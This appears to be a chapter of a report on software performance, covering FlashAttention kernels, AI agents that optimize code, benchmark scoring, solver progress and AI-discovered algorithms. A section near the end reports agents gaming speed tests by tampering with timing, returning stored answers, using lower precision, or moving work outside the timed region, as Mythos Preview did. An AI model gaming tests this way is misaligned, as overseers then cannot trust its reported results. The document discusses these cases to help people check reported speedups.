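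NVIDIA's next chip, the B200, doubled the speed of matrix multiplication per cycle but not that of exponentials. For a block of 128 queries and 128 keys, the matrix multiplications and the exponentials now take 1,024 cycles each. FlashAttention-3 doesn't run on the B200 because the chip doesn't support the H100's matrix instructions. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) moved some of the exponentials to the ordinary arithmetic units, which approximate them with a polynomial. Its kernel also skips the online softmax correction when the maximum has risen only slightly, and the final division accounts for this.

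| Kernel | Year | Chip | Best speed (TFLOP/s) | Share of official peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | 2022 | A100 | – | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-2 | 2023 | A100 | 230 | 73% |
| FlashAttention-2, unchanged | 2023 | H100 | 335 | 34% |
| FlashAttention-3 | 2024 | H100 | 740 | 75% |
| FlashAttention-3 | 2024 | B200 | does not run | – |
| FlashAttention-4 | 2026 | B200 | 1,613 | 71% |
| Stashuk and colleagues | 2026 | B200 | 1,787 | 79% |

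The 335 TFLOP/s include the slower backward pass, but Shah and colleagues also put FlashAttention-2 at 35 percent on the H100.

The last row comes from *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026). Its kernel subtracts a number fixed in advance instead of the running maximum, so it never has to correct earlier results. In a profile of the kernel, the matrix units were busy for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so a perfect schedule could gain only about 3.7 percent. Most of the remaining gap to the official peak is probably due to the chip's clock slowing down under heavy load.

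Some of this speed comes from lower precision. The kernel approximates exponentials more coarsely, and the error in one training gradient reached 1.5 percent, compared with 0.24 percent for FlashAttention-4. The record applies only when every token attends to every other. Language models usually let each token attend only to earlier ones, and in that case the new kernel's forward pass was 1.5 percent slower than FlashAttention-4's. Over all 24 forward and backward test cases, the new kernel was 7.3 percent faster.

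FlashAttention-2 speeds up a whole training run more when the texts are longer. Dao compared training a model with 1.3 billion weights using FlashAttention-2 and without any version of FlashAttention. Training with FlashAttention-2 was 1.4 times faster on texts of about 2,000 tokens and 3.1 times faster on texts of about 8,000 tokens.

### Slack after a change of hardware

The table supports the idea that slack returns with each new chip. The H100's peak speed is 3.2 times the A100's, but FlashAttention-2 ran only about 1.5 times as fast on the H100. FlashAttention-3 then sped up the forward pass by another factor of 1.5 to 2.0. On the B200, Zadouri and colleagues measured their kernel at 2.1 to 2.7 times the speed of a Triton kernel and 1.1 to 1.3 times the speed of cuDNN, NVIDIA's own library. Newer versions of cuDNN have adopted many of their techniques and are about as fast.

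Each rewrite brought the kernel back to 70 to 80 percent of peak, so the slack did not accumulate from one generation to the next, and the recoverable gain was roughly a factor of two each time. Some improvements also help older chips. FlashAttention-4 starts the longest pieces of work first, so that no part of the chip is left with a long job at the end. This ordering also made attention 4 to 14 percent faster on the older H200.

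A lower share of peak speed on a new chip doesn't always mean the software could run faster, however. The B200 can multiply 4-bit numbers four times as fast as 16-bit ones, but *Attn-QAT* (2026) reports that using 4-bit numbers for both of attention's multiplications brought no speedup, because computing the exponentials took as long as before and converting the attention weights to 4 bits added work. No amount of tuning could make the same method run four times as fast.

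*Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) found both recoverable and unrecoverable losses of speed on the B300, which has 1.5 times the 4-bit arithmetic rate of the earlier GB200. The B300 in the test had 148 processing units, and the GB200 had 152. A kernel that launched more than 148 pieces of work at once needed a second round on the B300, which left most of the units idle. Recompiling the kernel for the B300 fixed this. But on one long input, the B300 reached only 2,945 TFLOP/s, slightly less than the GB200's 2,998, because faster multiplication did not speed up the rest of the calculation.

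### Limits of the search space

A tuner can find only programs in its search space. According to *Flex Attention* (2024), PyTorch's compiler, TVM and Mirage all did poorly on variants of attention, because such tools usually optimize one matrix multiplication at a time and don't support online softmax well. *Neptune* (2025) shows why these tools could not simply join the loops. The joined program adds up exponentials before finding the row's maximum and gets a wrong answer, so compilers reject the change. Joining the loops is valid only with the correction factor, which ordinary rules for rearranging loops can't produce.

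Researchers have since added what was missing. Neptune inserts the correction automatically, and *Flashlight* (2025) adds the algebraic rules PyTorch's compiler needs to fuse attention into one kernel. *Blockbuster, Part 1* (2025) presents an algorithm that derives FlashAttention's fusion from plain attention, although it leaves online softmax to a separate step. Rediscovering a known kernel is weaker evidence than finding a new one, since the designers knew what their rules had to produce. But Blockbuster's algorithm also fused a normalization step with three matrix multiplications, a common combination in models such as Llama.

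The programming language can also restrict the search. The Triton kernel that was less than half as fast as FlashAttention-4 could not have matched it through better block sizes alone. Stashuk and colleagues wrote their faster kernel in TLX, an extension of Triton that gives programmers direct control over the chip's separate units and memories. Much of the speed difference therefore came from choices that ordinary Triton doesn't expose.

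Tuning is still useful after people redesign a kernel. FlashAttention-3's block sizes and number of pipeline stages compete for the same registers, and *Sim-FA* (2026) notes that FlashAttention-3's developers chose both by measurement. After that, further tuning of the same settings may gain little. For *Benchmarking Attention for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), researchers asked AI agents to adapt FlashAttention-4 to tabular data. The researchers' instructions state that the "parameter search space is exhausted" and require the agents to change the structure of the code.

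## Using AI agents to rewrite code, and checking the speedups they report

An autotuner can only choose among programs that somebody has described in advance. A language model can write any program, so it could also find a new way to organize the calculation. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a compiler, and act on the results. To speed up a program, it usually works in a loop:

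1. The agent reads the current code and writes a new version.
2. A compiler translates the new version and returns any error messages.
3. A test runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and compares their outputs.
4. If the outputs agree, a timer measures the new version.
5. The agent reads the result and decides what to change next.

Unlike a superoptimizer, most agents don't prove that the new program is equivalent to the old one, so the speedup they report is only as reliable as the test and the timer.

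### The Stanford kernels

In *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn’t Mean to Publish (Yet)*, Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang (2025) applied such a loop to ten single operations from KernelBench. They noticed that a model repeatedly revising one program tends to get stuck on small variations, so they had OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro describe several ideas in words, write several versions of each, and start the next round from the fastest. Most of the best kernels appeared in the fourth or fifth of five rounds.

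One of their examples is a convolution, an operation that slides small filters over an image. PyTorch took 1.41 milliseconds.

| Round | Main change | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Direct translation into a GPU kernel | 7.02 |
| 1 | Read unchanging data through a separate cache | 7.54 |
| 2 | Turn the convolution into a 16-bit matrix multiplication | 3.46 |
| 3 | Fetch data during the arithmetic | 3.67 |
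| 4 | Start again from a matrix multiplication kernel found earlier | 3.46 |
| 5 | Store position calculations instead of repeating them | 1.91 |
| 6 | Do the same for a further set of positions | 1.37 |

The researchers wrote the idea for round 4 themselves, so the search was not fully automatic. Their final convolution kernel was 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's. The table shows all five published results, measured on an NVIDIA L40S.

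| Operation | Speed relative to ordinary PyTorch |
|---|---|
| Multiplying two 4096-by-4096 matrices | 101% |
| Softmax | 112% |
| Convolution | 180% |
| Convolution and two further operations, fused | 290% |
| Layer normalization | 484% |

Lower precision explains part of these gains. The PyTorch versions use 32-bit numbers, but KernelBench allows lower precision and accepts answers that differ by up to 0.01. Rounding a number near 1 to the common 16-bit format changes it by at most 0.0005, so a 16-bit program can pass easily. In the worked example with two layers, the H100's 16-bit matrix units had about 15 times the peak rate of its ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The convolution kernel switched to 16 bits in round 2, so part of its 180 percent comes from lower precision.

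Layer normalization, which rescales a group of numbers to a standard average and spread, shows the effect of a weak baseline. Any kernel has to read all 67 million input numbers and write as many results, moving 537 MB in total, and it does little arithmetic on each number. The new kernel can't have run faster than the memory allows, so its 4.84x speedup means that PyTorch's kernel took at least 4.84 times the minimum time and used at most about a fifth of the available memory bandwidth.

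The shape of the input is a likely reason. KernelBench's version normalizes 16 groups of 4.2 million numbers each, whereas a language model normalizes thousands of groups of a few thousand numbers each. A kernel written for many short groups can leave most of the chip idle when given only 16 long ones. The 484 percent result is therefore weak evidence of how much faster layer normalization could run in a language model.

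Fusion accounts for some of the gain in the fourth row. Against PyTorch's compiler, which also fuses operations, that kernel reached 189 percent instead of 290.

KernelBench normally scores a model by the share of its kernels that are correct and exceed a chosen speedup over ordinary PyTorch. That is a low bar for many of the problems, where Huang and colleagues found average headroom of 4.3 to 54.6, depending on the level. The measured speedups also depend heavily on the tests. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a re-evaluation with stricter checks that reduced the best KernelBench model's speedup from 1.43 to 0.88, meaning its kernels were slower than the programs they were supposed to replace.

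### Anthropic's training-code test

Anthropic, which develops Claude, gives each new model the same task. The model must make a training program for a small language model run as fast as possible while the program still passes a fixed set of tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports average speedups of about 3x for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52x for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach a 4x speedup.

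Anthropic has not published the starting code. In its report on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes it only as a "CPU-only small language model training implementation". The human figure of 4 comes from an expert's reference solution.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that earlier runs had used different types of processor, which affected the measured speedups. It repeated the test on one processor type, with about 30 attempts per model. It calculated the speedup for each attempt by dividing the original running time by the fastest time the model achieved with all tests passing.

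| Model | Average speedup on the fixed processor |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 60.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.6 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 69.6 |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gave the original figure as 51.91. The re-run raised it to 60.8 without any change in the model, so the original figure was uncertain by at least a sixth. The change over the year is much larger than that uncertainty.

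Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 because it usually judged its result good enough and stopped after one round of further improvements. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best, so the test measures persistence as well as skill.

The starting code was so inefficient that it could run at least 52 times faster on average, and later results raise this lower bound to about 70. The expert's version, at four times the original speed, could still run at least 17 times faster. If the fast versions do the same arithmetic as the original, the original used less than 2 percent of the processor's capacity.

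Production code can't be sped up that much. Llama 3's largest training run, for example, could run at most 2.4 times faster while doing the same arithmetic. Anthropic itself warns that the result "should not be read as a real-world training speedup" and recommends comparing models with one another, or with a human, on the same task.

The comparison with a human depends on how much time the human gets. In a separate test, models speed up a single kernel. Anthropic estimates that a person could make that kernel 4 times faster in one hour, 200 times faster in eight hours and 300 times faster in forty. Mythos Preview's best attempt made it 399 times faster. A person with a week to work on the training code might also speed it up by far more than 4 times, but Anthropic gives no estimate for that.

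### Scoring kernels against the hardware limit

SOL-ExecBench, the NVIDIA benchmark of 235 problems from current AI models, scores a kernel by how close it comes to the speed-of-light bound:

score = (baseline − bound) ÷ ((kernel's time − bound) + (baseline − bound))

A kernel that gives wrong answers scores 0. A correct kernel scores 0.5 if it is as slow as the baseline and 1 if it reaches the bound. For example, if the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the bound is 20, a correct kernel scores 0.5 at 100 microseconds and 1 at 20.

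| Kernel's time (µs) | Speedup over baseline | Time ÷ bound | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 49 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.73 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 1.00 |

In March 2026, NVIDIA's own agents achieved a median score of 0.732. This means that they had removed 63 percent of the excess time (the difference between the baseline and the bound), not that their programs ran at 73 percent of the hardware limit. With that score, the kernel in the table would still take 2.5 times as long as the bound. If the bound were 2 microseconds instead of 20, the same score would correspond to 38 microseconds, or 19 times the bound.

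Lin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.10 between speedup and remaining distance from the bound, partly because the programs had different amounts of headroom to begin with. Speedup multiplied by remaining distance equals the original headroom, so a program with a headroom of 2 can reach the bound by becoming twice as fast, while one with a headroom of 100 would still be far from it after a much larger speedup.

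The 0.732 score was measured against the PyTorch reference code, which NVIDIA wrote to be readable rather than fast. NVIDIA then planned to make the agents' improved programs the new baseline. Under the new rules, a program that had scored 0.732 would score 0.5, so scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

### The leaderboard in November 2026

On November 11, 2026, Amazon's CompoundingKernel ranked first on all three public leaderboards it had entered. Its agents, all based on Claude Opus 5.5, started from the PyTorch code and had no access to official scores. NVIDIA's site accepted a kernel as correct for all 235 problems. On the three leaderboards' 209 problems, the kernels were 4.4 times as fast as the new baseline by geometric mean and 3.8 times as fast by median.

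Qu and colleagues also report how much faster a perfect kernel would be than that baseline. Dividing this figure by the speedup gives how much faster the code could still get.

| Leaderboard | Problems | Score | Speedup over baseline | Speedup at the bound | Remaining headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 94 | 0.823 | 4.0 | about 10 | about 2.5 |
| Sequences of operations | 82 | 0.819 | 3.6 | about 10 | about 2.8 |
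| Low-precision kernels | 33 | 0.910 | 9.2 | about 38 | about 4 |

These results show that kernels written directly for the chip can be about four times as fast as the baseline programs, which used only PyTorch and standard Python packages. Some of the remaining factor of 2.5 to 4 probably can't be achieved, because the bound leaves out some unavoidable costs.

The low-precision kernels have the highest score but also the most room left to speed up. They started much further from the bound, and the score changes little once most of the excess time is gone.

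The speedups also varied widely between problems. The kernels for 39 problems were at least ten times as fast as the baseline, and one was 1,062 times as fast. But 21 of the 209 were less than 1.5 times as fast, and two of those were slower than the baseline. Plain matrix multiplications and complete model layers were among the furthest from the bound.

### What limits the agents' search

CompoundingKernel ran more than a thousand agents at once, but the first 2 percent of the kernels tested produced 81 percent of the total gain in score across all 235 problems.

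Adding agents did not speed up the search when they had to wait for a GPU. In an early phase, about five jobs were waiting for each GPU, yet the GPUs were busy only 13 percent of the time. Each job reserved a GPU while CPUs were still compiling its code. Moving the compilation elsewhere, along with several smaller changes, let the system test 3.6 times as many kernels per hour.

Another experiment had a language model decide which earlier kernel to improve next and how, and compared it with a fixed rule on 38 problems. Each method had 24 hours. The model got better results on 35 of the problems, but mainly because it made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. With the same number of attempts, it did better on only 15.

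The best program often descended from one that was slower than the best known at the time. In one attention problem, the agents replaced a kernel that was 9.7 times as fast as the baseline with a new design that was only 1.5 times as fast as the baseline. Two steps later, a version of the new design was 14.0 times as fast, and its descendants eventually reached 27.4 times. A search that kept only the fastest program would have discarded the new design. In 75 of the 235 problems, the best kernel had at least one ancestor that was more than 10 percent slower than the best kernel known at the time.

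### Rewriting whole AI systems

Faster kernels help only if the system spends much of its time in them. *RSIBench-Infra* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 complete systems for training AI models or serving them to users. The agents started from officially recommended setups, could change any part of the software, and had eight hours per task. A result counted only if the model still passed a quality test.

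Of 130 results, 66 percent were more than 1.1 times as fast as the official setup. Among the six agents that attempted all 20 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, with a median speedup of 1.33, and the weakest had a median of 1.09. Claude Opus 5.5 had a median of 1.34, but on only ten tasks.

These gains are much smaller than those on SOL-ExecBench, only partly because there was limited room for improvement. Wu and colleagues estimated a hardware limit for each system, and the median official setup ran at about a third of it, so a system running at that limit would be about three times as fast. For the four training systems, the possible speedup ranged from 1.5x to 2.7x.

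On some tasks, agents recovered far more than the median.

| Model being served | Official setup as share of limit | Largest possible speedup | Speedup achieved | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA2.1-mini | 14% | 6.9 | 6.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Inkling | 18% | 5.6 | 3.3 | Qwen3.8-Max |
| GLM-5.3 | 30% | 3.3 | 1.8 | GPT-6 Astra |

Unlike most language models, LLaDA2.1-mini generates text by refining many tokens at once instead of writing them one by one. Claude changed how the system processed blocks of text and reused earlier results, which brought it to 88 percent of the estimated limit.

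Agents most often succeeded when they used techniques that already existed. Of the 23 submissions that used speculative decoding, 22 beat the official setup by more than 10 percent, as did all 15 that used specialized matrix multiplication kernels. Changes to caching and memory use were more common but succeeded less often, in 31 of 39 submissions.

Nine of the 130 results received no credit. Four systems failed to start properly, four failed the quality test, and one broke the rules by changing a setting that affects the model's output. One training system ran 1.25 times as fast as the official setup, but its training no longer matched the original closely enough.

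The 1.33 is probably not the most current agents could achieve. GPT-6 Astra used only 3 hours and 36 minutes of its eight hours on average, and each agent had a single attempt at each task. With only one attempt per task, small differences between agents also mean little. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on whole applications, warns that a single run can't rank agents whose scores are only a few points apart.

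### Speedups that come from gaming the test

An agent that tries thousands of changes may find a flaw in the test instead of a faster program. In February 2025, Sakana AI reported that its AI-written kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. The company corrected the results after outside users found that its system had exploited a weakness in the evaluation.

When NVIDIA ran its agents on SOL-ExecBench, its checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 percent. The most common violation, found in 6.4 percent of all submissions, was using lower precision than the problem allowed. Other submissions interfered with the timing or returned stored answers. A separate language model reviewed the code for such tricks, and people inspected any program intended for the baseline.

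A more capable model may find tricks that earlier checks don't cover. In Anthropic's training-code test, Mythos Preview moved work outside the timed part of the program, which no earlier model had done in that test. Anthropic excluded the affected attempts from the average. Including them would have raised the published speedup above 52, and readers couldn't have detected the error from the number alone.

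### A checklist for reported speedups

Six questions catch most of the problems.

- What is the baseline? The Amazon team's kernels looked 2.1 times better against PyTorch's compiler than against NVIDIA's stronger baseline. The best comparison is with the fastest program that people already use for the task.
- Do both programs use the same precision? If not, the tolerance should match the errors that users can accept. NVIDIA sets it separately for most problems, by running the reference program repeatedly and allowing a 25 percent margin.
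- Does the gain hold for other input sizes? KernelBench uses one size per problem, so a kernel can be fast for that size alone. One of the Amazon team's early kernels passed the official tests at 5.7 times the baseline's speed but lost accuracy on larger inputs. Fixing it lowered the speedup to 4.2, although later versions reached 15.2.
- Are the answers correct for unusual inputs? Another kernel worked for every size but failed when the numbers became very large. Its safe replacement was, at first, less than a third as fast.
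- How did the researchers measure time? They should fix the chip's clock, clear the cache and report a typical run, not the luckiest one. In one case from Anthropic, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, and recorded 7.47 microseconds as a new best, although the typical time was 7.58.
- How much of the whole program does the improved part take? Amdahl's law then gives the overall speedup.

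The Amazon team's figures show how much a reported speedup can depend on the baseline and the timing method. On the team's own machines, the kernels were 11.2 times as fast as programs from PyTorch's compiler, but 5.3 times as fast as NVIDIA's stronger baseline. With NVIDIA's official timing, which fixes the chip at a lower clock speed, the speedup over NVIDIA's baseline falls to 4.5 times.

If these kernels took over work that accounts for 40 percent of a serving system's running time, then by Amdahl's law the system would run 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4/4.5), or about 1.45, times as fast. Qu and colleagues also expect the gain in a real serving system to be smaller than their kernel speedups because such systems already use tuned kernels. If those existing kernels were twice as fast as NVIDIA's baseline, the system would run only about 1.29 times as fast.

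## Replacing the algorithm: how much faster exact problems can be solved

Rewriting a program without changing its algorithm can at best make it do its arithmetic as fast as the hardware allows. A better algorithm needs less arithmetic, which lowers the minimum running time, and the reduction usually grows with the size of the problem.

Suppose a program has to find the run of adjacent numbers with the largest sum in a list of n positive and negative numbers. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traces the history of this problem. In 1977, the mathematician Ulf Grenander posed it with a brute-force solution that takes about n³ steps. Grenander soon reduced this to n², and Shamos to n log n, where log n is the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1. In 1982, Kadane found a method that takes only about n steps. The table shows the running times at a billion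 steps per second.

| Steps | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| n³ | 1 ms | 1 second | 32 years |
| n² | 0.01 ms | 1 ms | 17 minutes |
| n log n | 0.0007 ms | 0.01 ms | 20 ms |
| n | 0.0001 ms | 0.001 ms | 1 ms |

The n³ program would take 12 days to process a million numbers even if tuning made it a thousand times faster. For a hundred numbers, all four methods finish within a millisecond.

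These growth rates leave out constant factors. A method that takes 1,000 × n steps is slower than one that takes n² steps when n is below 1,000.

### How fast algorithms have improved

Sherry and Thompson collected algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and sorted them into 113 families, each solving one problem. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it gives exact answers and its worst-case number of steps grows more slowly as the input gets larger. They then compared the yearly gains with those of computer chips.

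| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Around half of the families barely improved at any problem size. Another 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, mostly because someone found a method that takes at most n³ steps for n items to replace one whose steps grow exponentially (doubling, for example, with each added item).

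The figures ignore constant factors, so they would overstate the gains if newer algorithms carried more overhead. Sherry and Thompson could check this for 65 percent of the families, and including the constants hardly changed the gains. They warn that the families they couldn't check, such as matrix multiplication, may have the largest constants.

A yearly rate also makes progress look steadier than it was. The 113 families had 163 improvements in total over eight decades, or about two a year. A typical family had one or two jumps and long periods without change.

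Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found smoother progress across satisfiability problems (a type of logic puzzle), chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, planning problems and machine learning. The gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware. Chess programs, for example, gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, around half of them from faster computers.

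The two studies measure different things. A chess program or a commercial solver combines hundreds of techniques, and its developers test it on many positions or problems, so individual jumps average out. Grace's domains are also not a random sample, because people tend to publish records for fields that are improving. In satisfiability competitions, where the organizers planned the measurements in advance, solvers improved by only 5 to 15 percent a year.

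### Solvers: separating software from hardware

The best measurements come from solvers for planning problems. Airlines and logistics companies use these solvers to find the cheapest plan that meets a list of constraints. In a linear program, every cost and constraint is a weighted sum of the variables. An integer program also requires some variables, such as the number of trucks, to be whole numbers, which makes it much harder to solve.

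In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), Koch, Berthold and colleagues compared the best solvers from around 2001 with those from 2020. To isolate the effect of hardware, they ran one old solver on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern Intel processor, where it ran about 20 times as fast. Better software gave a further speedup of about 9 times for linear programs and 50 times for integer programs. The software gains equal about 12 percent a year for linear programs and 23 percent for integer programs, compared with 17 percent for the hardware.

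The speedup varied enormously from problem to problem. On one integer program, the old solver split the problem into 28,354 cases and took 32 hours. The new one needed a single case and took 2.67 seconds. That is a 43,725-fold speedup, of which faster hardware accounts for a factor of about 20. On another problem, the total speedup was 57-fold. The averages leave out 149 problems that none of the old solvers could finish within 24 hours.

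Other estimates are far higher. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold software speedup for integer programs between 1991 and 2015. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that integer programming solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware, which compounds to a speedup of about 700,000-fold.

Part of the difference comes from the period, since solvers improved especially fast in the late 1990s, but the method of comparison may matter even more. Koch and colleagues describe a direct comparison of the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX, a commercial solver, in which the later version was 68 times faster. Grace reproduces a comparison of successive CPLEX versions over the same years, in which speed roughly doubled every year, for a total speedup of about 65,000 times.

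Time limits probably explain much of this gap. In the direct comparison, the 1991 version solved only 15 percent of the problems within the 30,000-second limit. When a solver fails, researchers usually record the limit as its running time, so a problem that would have taken a year counts as about eight hours. This error is smaller in comparisons between successive versions, because they differ less.

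Some of the largest gains came from ideas published long before. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes an almost tenfold speedup from one solver version to the next, which the solver's developers labeled "Mining Theoretical Backlog". The new version used cutting planes, extra constraints that exclude fractional solutions without excluding any whole-number ones. Ralph Gomory had published such cuts in 1958, about forty years earlier.

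Solvers are still improving. In 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used GPUs, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports continuing gains from running linear programs on GPUs. For satisfiability problems, *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020) compared new solvers on 20-year-old computers with 20-year-old solvers on new computers, and found that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware.

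### How AI systems search for algorithms

In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor turned the search for matrix multiplication methods into a game. The game starts with a three-dimensional table of numbers that records which products of entries add up to each entry of the result. On each move, the player chooses one multiplication and subtracts its contribution from the table. The game ends when only zeros remain, so the number of moves equals the number of multiplications in the method. AlphaTensor learned to play by reinforcement learning and found a method for 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but that method works only in binary arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0.

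AlphaEvolve, the coding agent that sped up Gemini's training, searches for programs instead of moves. Google DeepMind describes a repeating loop:

1. Software selects earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
2. Two language models propose changes. A fast one supplies many ideas and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ones.
3. An automatic evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
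4. The program and its score go into the database, where an evolutionary algorithm decides which programs to use in later prompts.

For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches numerically for multiplication methods, rather than writing a method directly. One version of that program went through 15 rounds of changes. Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in 20 percent.

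The loop needs an automatic score that reliably measures what people want. Matrix multiplication is ideal for this, because a program can check a method exactly and count its multiplications.

### A worked example: 48 multiplications instead of 49

Strassen's method multiplies 2-by-2 matrices using seven multiplications, so applying it twice to multiply 4-by-4 matrices takes 49. In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

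As with Strassen's method, the saving repeats at every level of recursion. For n-by-n matrices, the number of multiplications grows as n to the power log 48 ÷ log 4, or 2.792, compared with log 49 ÷ log 4, or 2.807, for Strassen's method. Multiplying matrices with 4⁵, or 1024, rows takes five levels of recursion and needs (48/49)⁵, or 90.2 percent, as many multiplications as Strassen's method.

The original method was of little use for real numbers, because multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic converted it into one that uses only fractions (*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, 2025) and then reduced its rounding errors (*A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, 2026).

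Counting additions as well as multiplications changes the comparison with Strassen's method. The most efficient version by Dumas and colleagues takes about 7 × n^2.792 operations in total, while the most efficient variant of Strassen's method takes about 5 × n^2.807. The table gives both counts for 1024-by-1024 matrices, with recursion down to single numbers.

| Method | Multiplications (millions) | All operations (millions) |
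|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,074 | 2,147 |
| Strassen, economical variant | 282 | 1,412 |
| 48 multiplications, economical variant | 255 | 1,784 |

The new method uses 10 percent fewer multiplications but 26 percent more operations in total. At this depth of recursion, it would need fewer operations only for matrices with more than about 6 billion rows.

Practical programs stop recursing after a few levels and multiply the remaining blocks with a tuned kernel. Multiplying two blocks takes far longer than adding them, so the extra additions matter less. But a single level of the new method replaces 49 block multiplications with 48, which saves at most 2 percent.

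### The results of 2026

In 2026, AI systems found a series of algorithms that are asymptotically faster, meaning that the algorithms need fewer steps once the input is large enough. In August, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the best known exponent for multiplying very large matrices from 2.371339 to 2.371177. In October, OpenAI published an AI-written proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25.

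Xie (2026) notes in *What the Machine Invented* that OpenAI's proof showed such algorithms exist without constructing one. Within weeks, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gave an explicit algorithm. For the 4096-by-4096 matrices of the MIT example, n^2.25 is 512 times smaller than n³, but that ratio leaves out the constant factor that makes such methods impractical.

Anthropic's Claude found faster algorithms for two other famous problems. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes n³ steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) present Claude's algorithm, which they simplified and extended, in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic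 APSP*. The algorithm takes about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP.

Others improved some of these results within days. The first AI-found method for multiplying n-digit numbers lowered the exponent of the logarithm by only 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵. By October 12, the reduction had grown to about 0.0015, according to the tracking site Big O Speedrun. The table lists improved bounds and the speedup they would bring for n = 1 million if the new methods had no extra overhead.

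| Problem | Earlier bound | Improved bound | Speedup without overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying n-digit numbers | n log n | n (log n)^0.9985 | 1.005 |
| Fourier transform | n log n | n (log n)^0.9990 | 1.003 |
| 3SUM | n² | n^1.962 | 1.7 |
| All-pairs shortest paths | n³ | n^2.9995 | 1.007 |
| Matrix multiplication | n^2.371 | n^2.25 | 5.3 |

The last row compares two theoretical methods that nobody uses in practice. In *What AI math is like*, vitalik.eth (2026) judges that most of the year's new algorithms have constants too large for the algorithms to help at any practical input size.

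AI's practical gains have come mostly from work other than developing faster exact algorithms, such as tuning kernels or finding better rules of thumb for a company's own data. For example, Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve found delivery routes 10.4 percent more efficient than a logistics company's previous ones. These routes are better, but the result doesn't show that routes can be computed faster.

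### Algorithms that win only at impractical sizes

A simple formula shows why a small improvement in the exponent rarely helps. Suppose a new method has C times the overhead of the old one, but its exponent is lower by d. It wins once n^d exceeds C, so the crossover size is

n = C^(1/d)

If the n^1.9992 method for 3SUM had twice the overhead of the standard n^2 method, it would be faster only on inputs of more than 2^1250 numbers, which is more than any computer could store. With the same overhead, the n^1.962 method would be faster above roughly 80 million numbers. With ten times the overhead, that threshold would rise to about 10^26.

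The most extreme case concerns 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of clauses with three conditions each. Since 1999, many computer scientists had assumed that the time this takes must grow exponentially with n, an assumption called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an algorithm that disproves it. (Moon (2026), in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, covers OpenAI's announcement.)

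*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates how large a problem must be before Anthropic's algorithm is faster than the best older ones. For counting all solutions to problems with as many clauses as variables, the published version becomes faster at about 2^33,858 clauses. Majdoddin's improvements reduce this to 2^420, or about 10^126, which is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For general 3-SAT, the improved estimate is 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

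A practical version would need a different construction, not just better constants, because Majdoddin proved that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can outperform existing algorithms on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

### Where little slack remains

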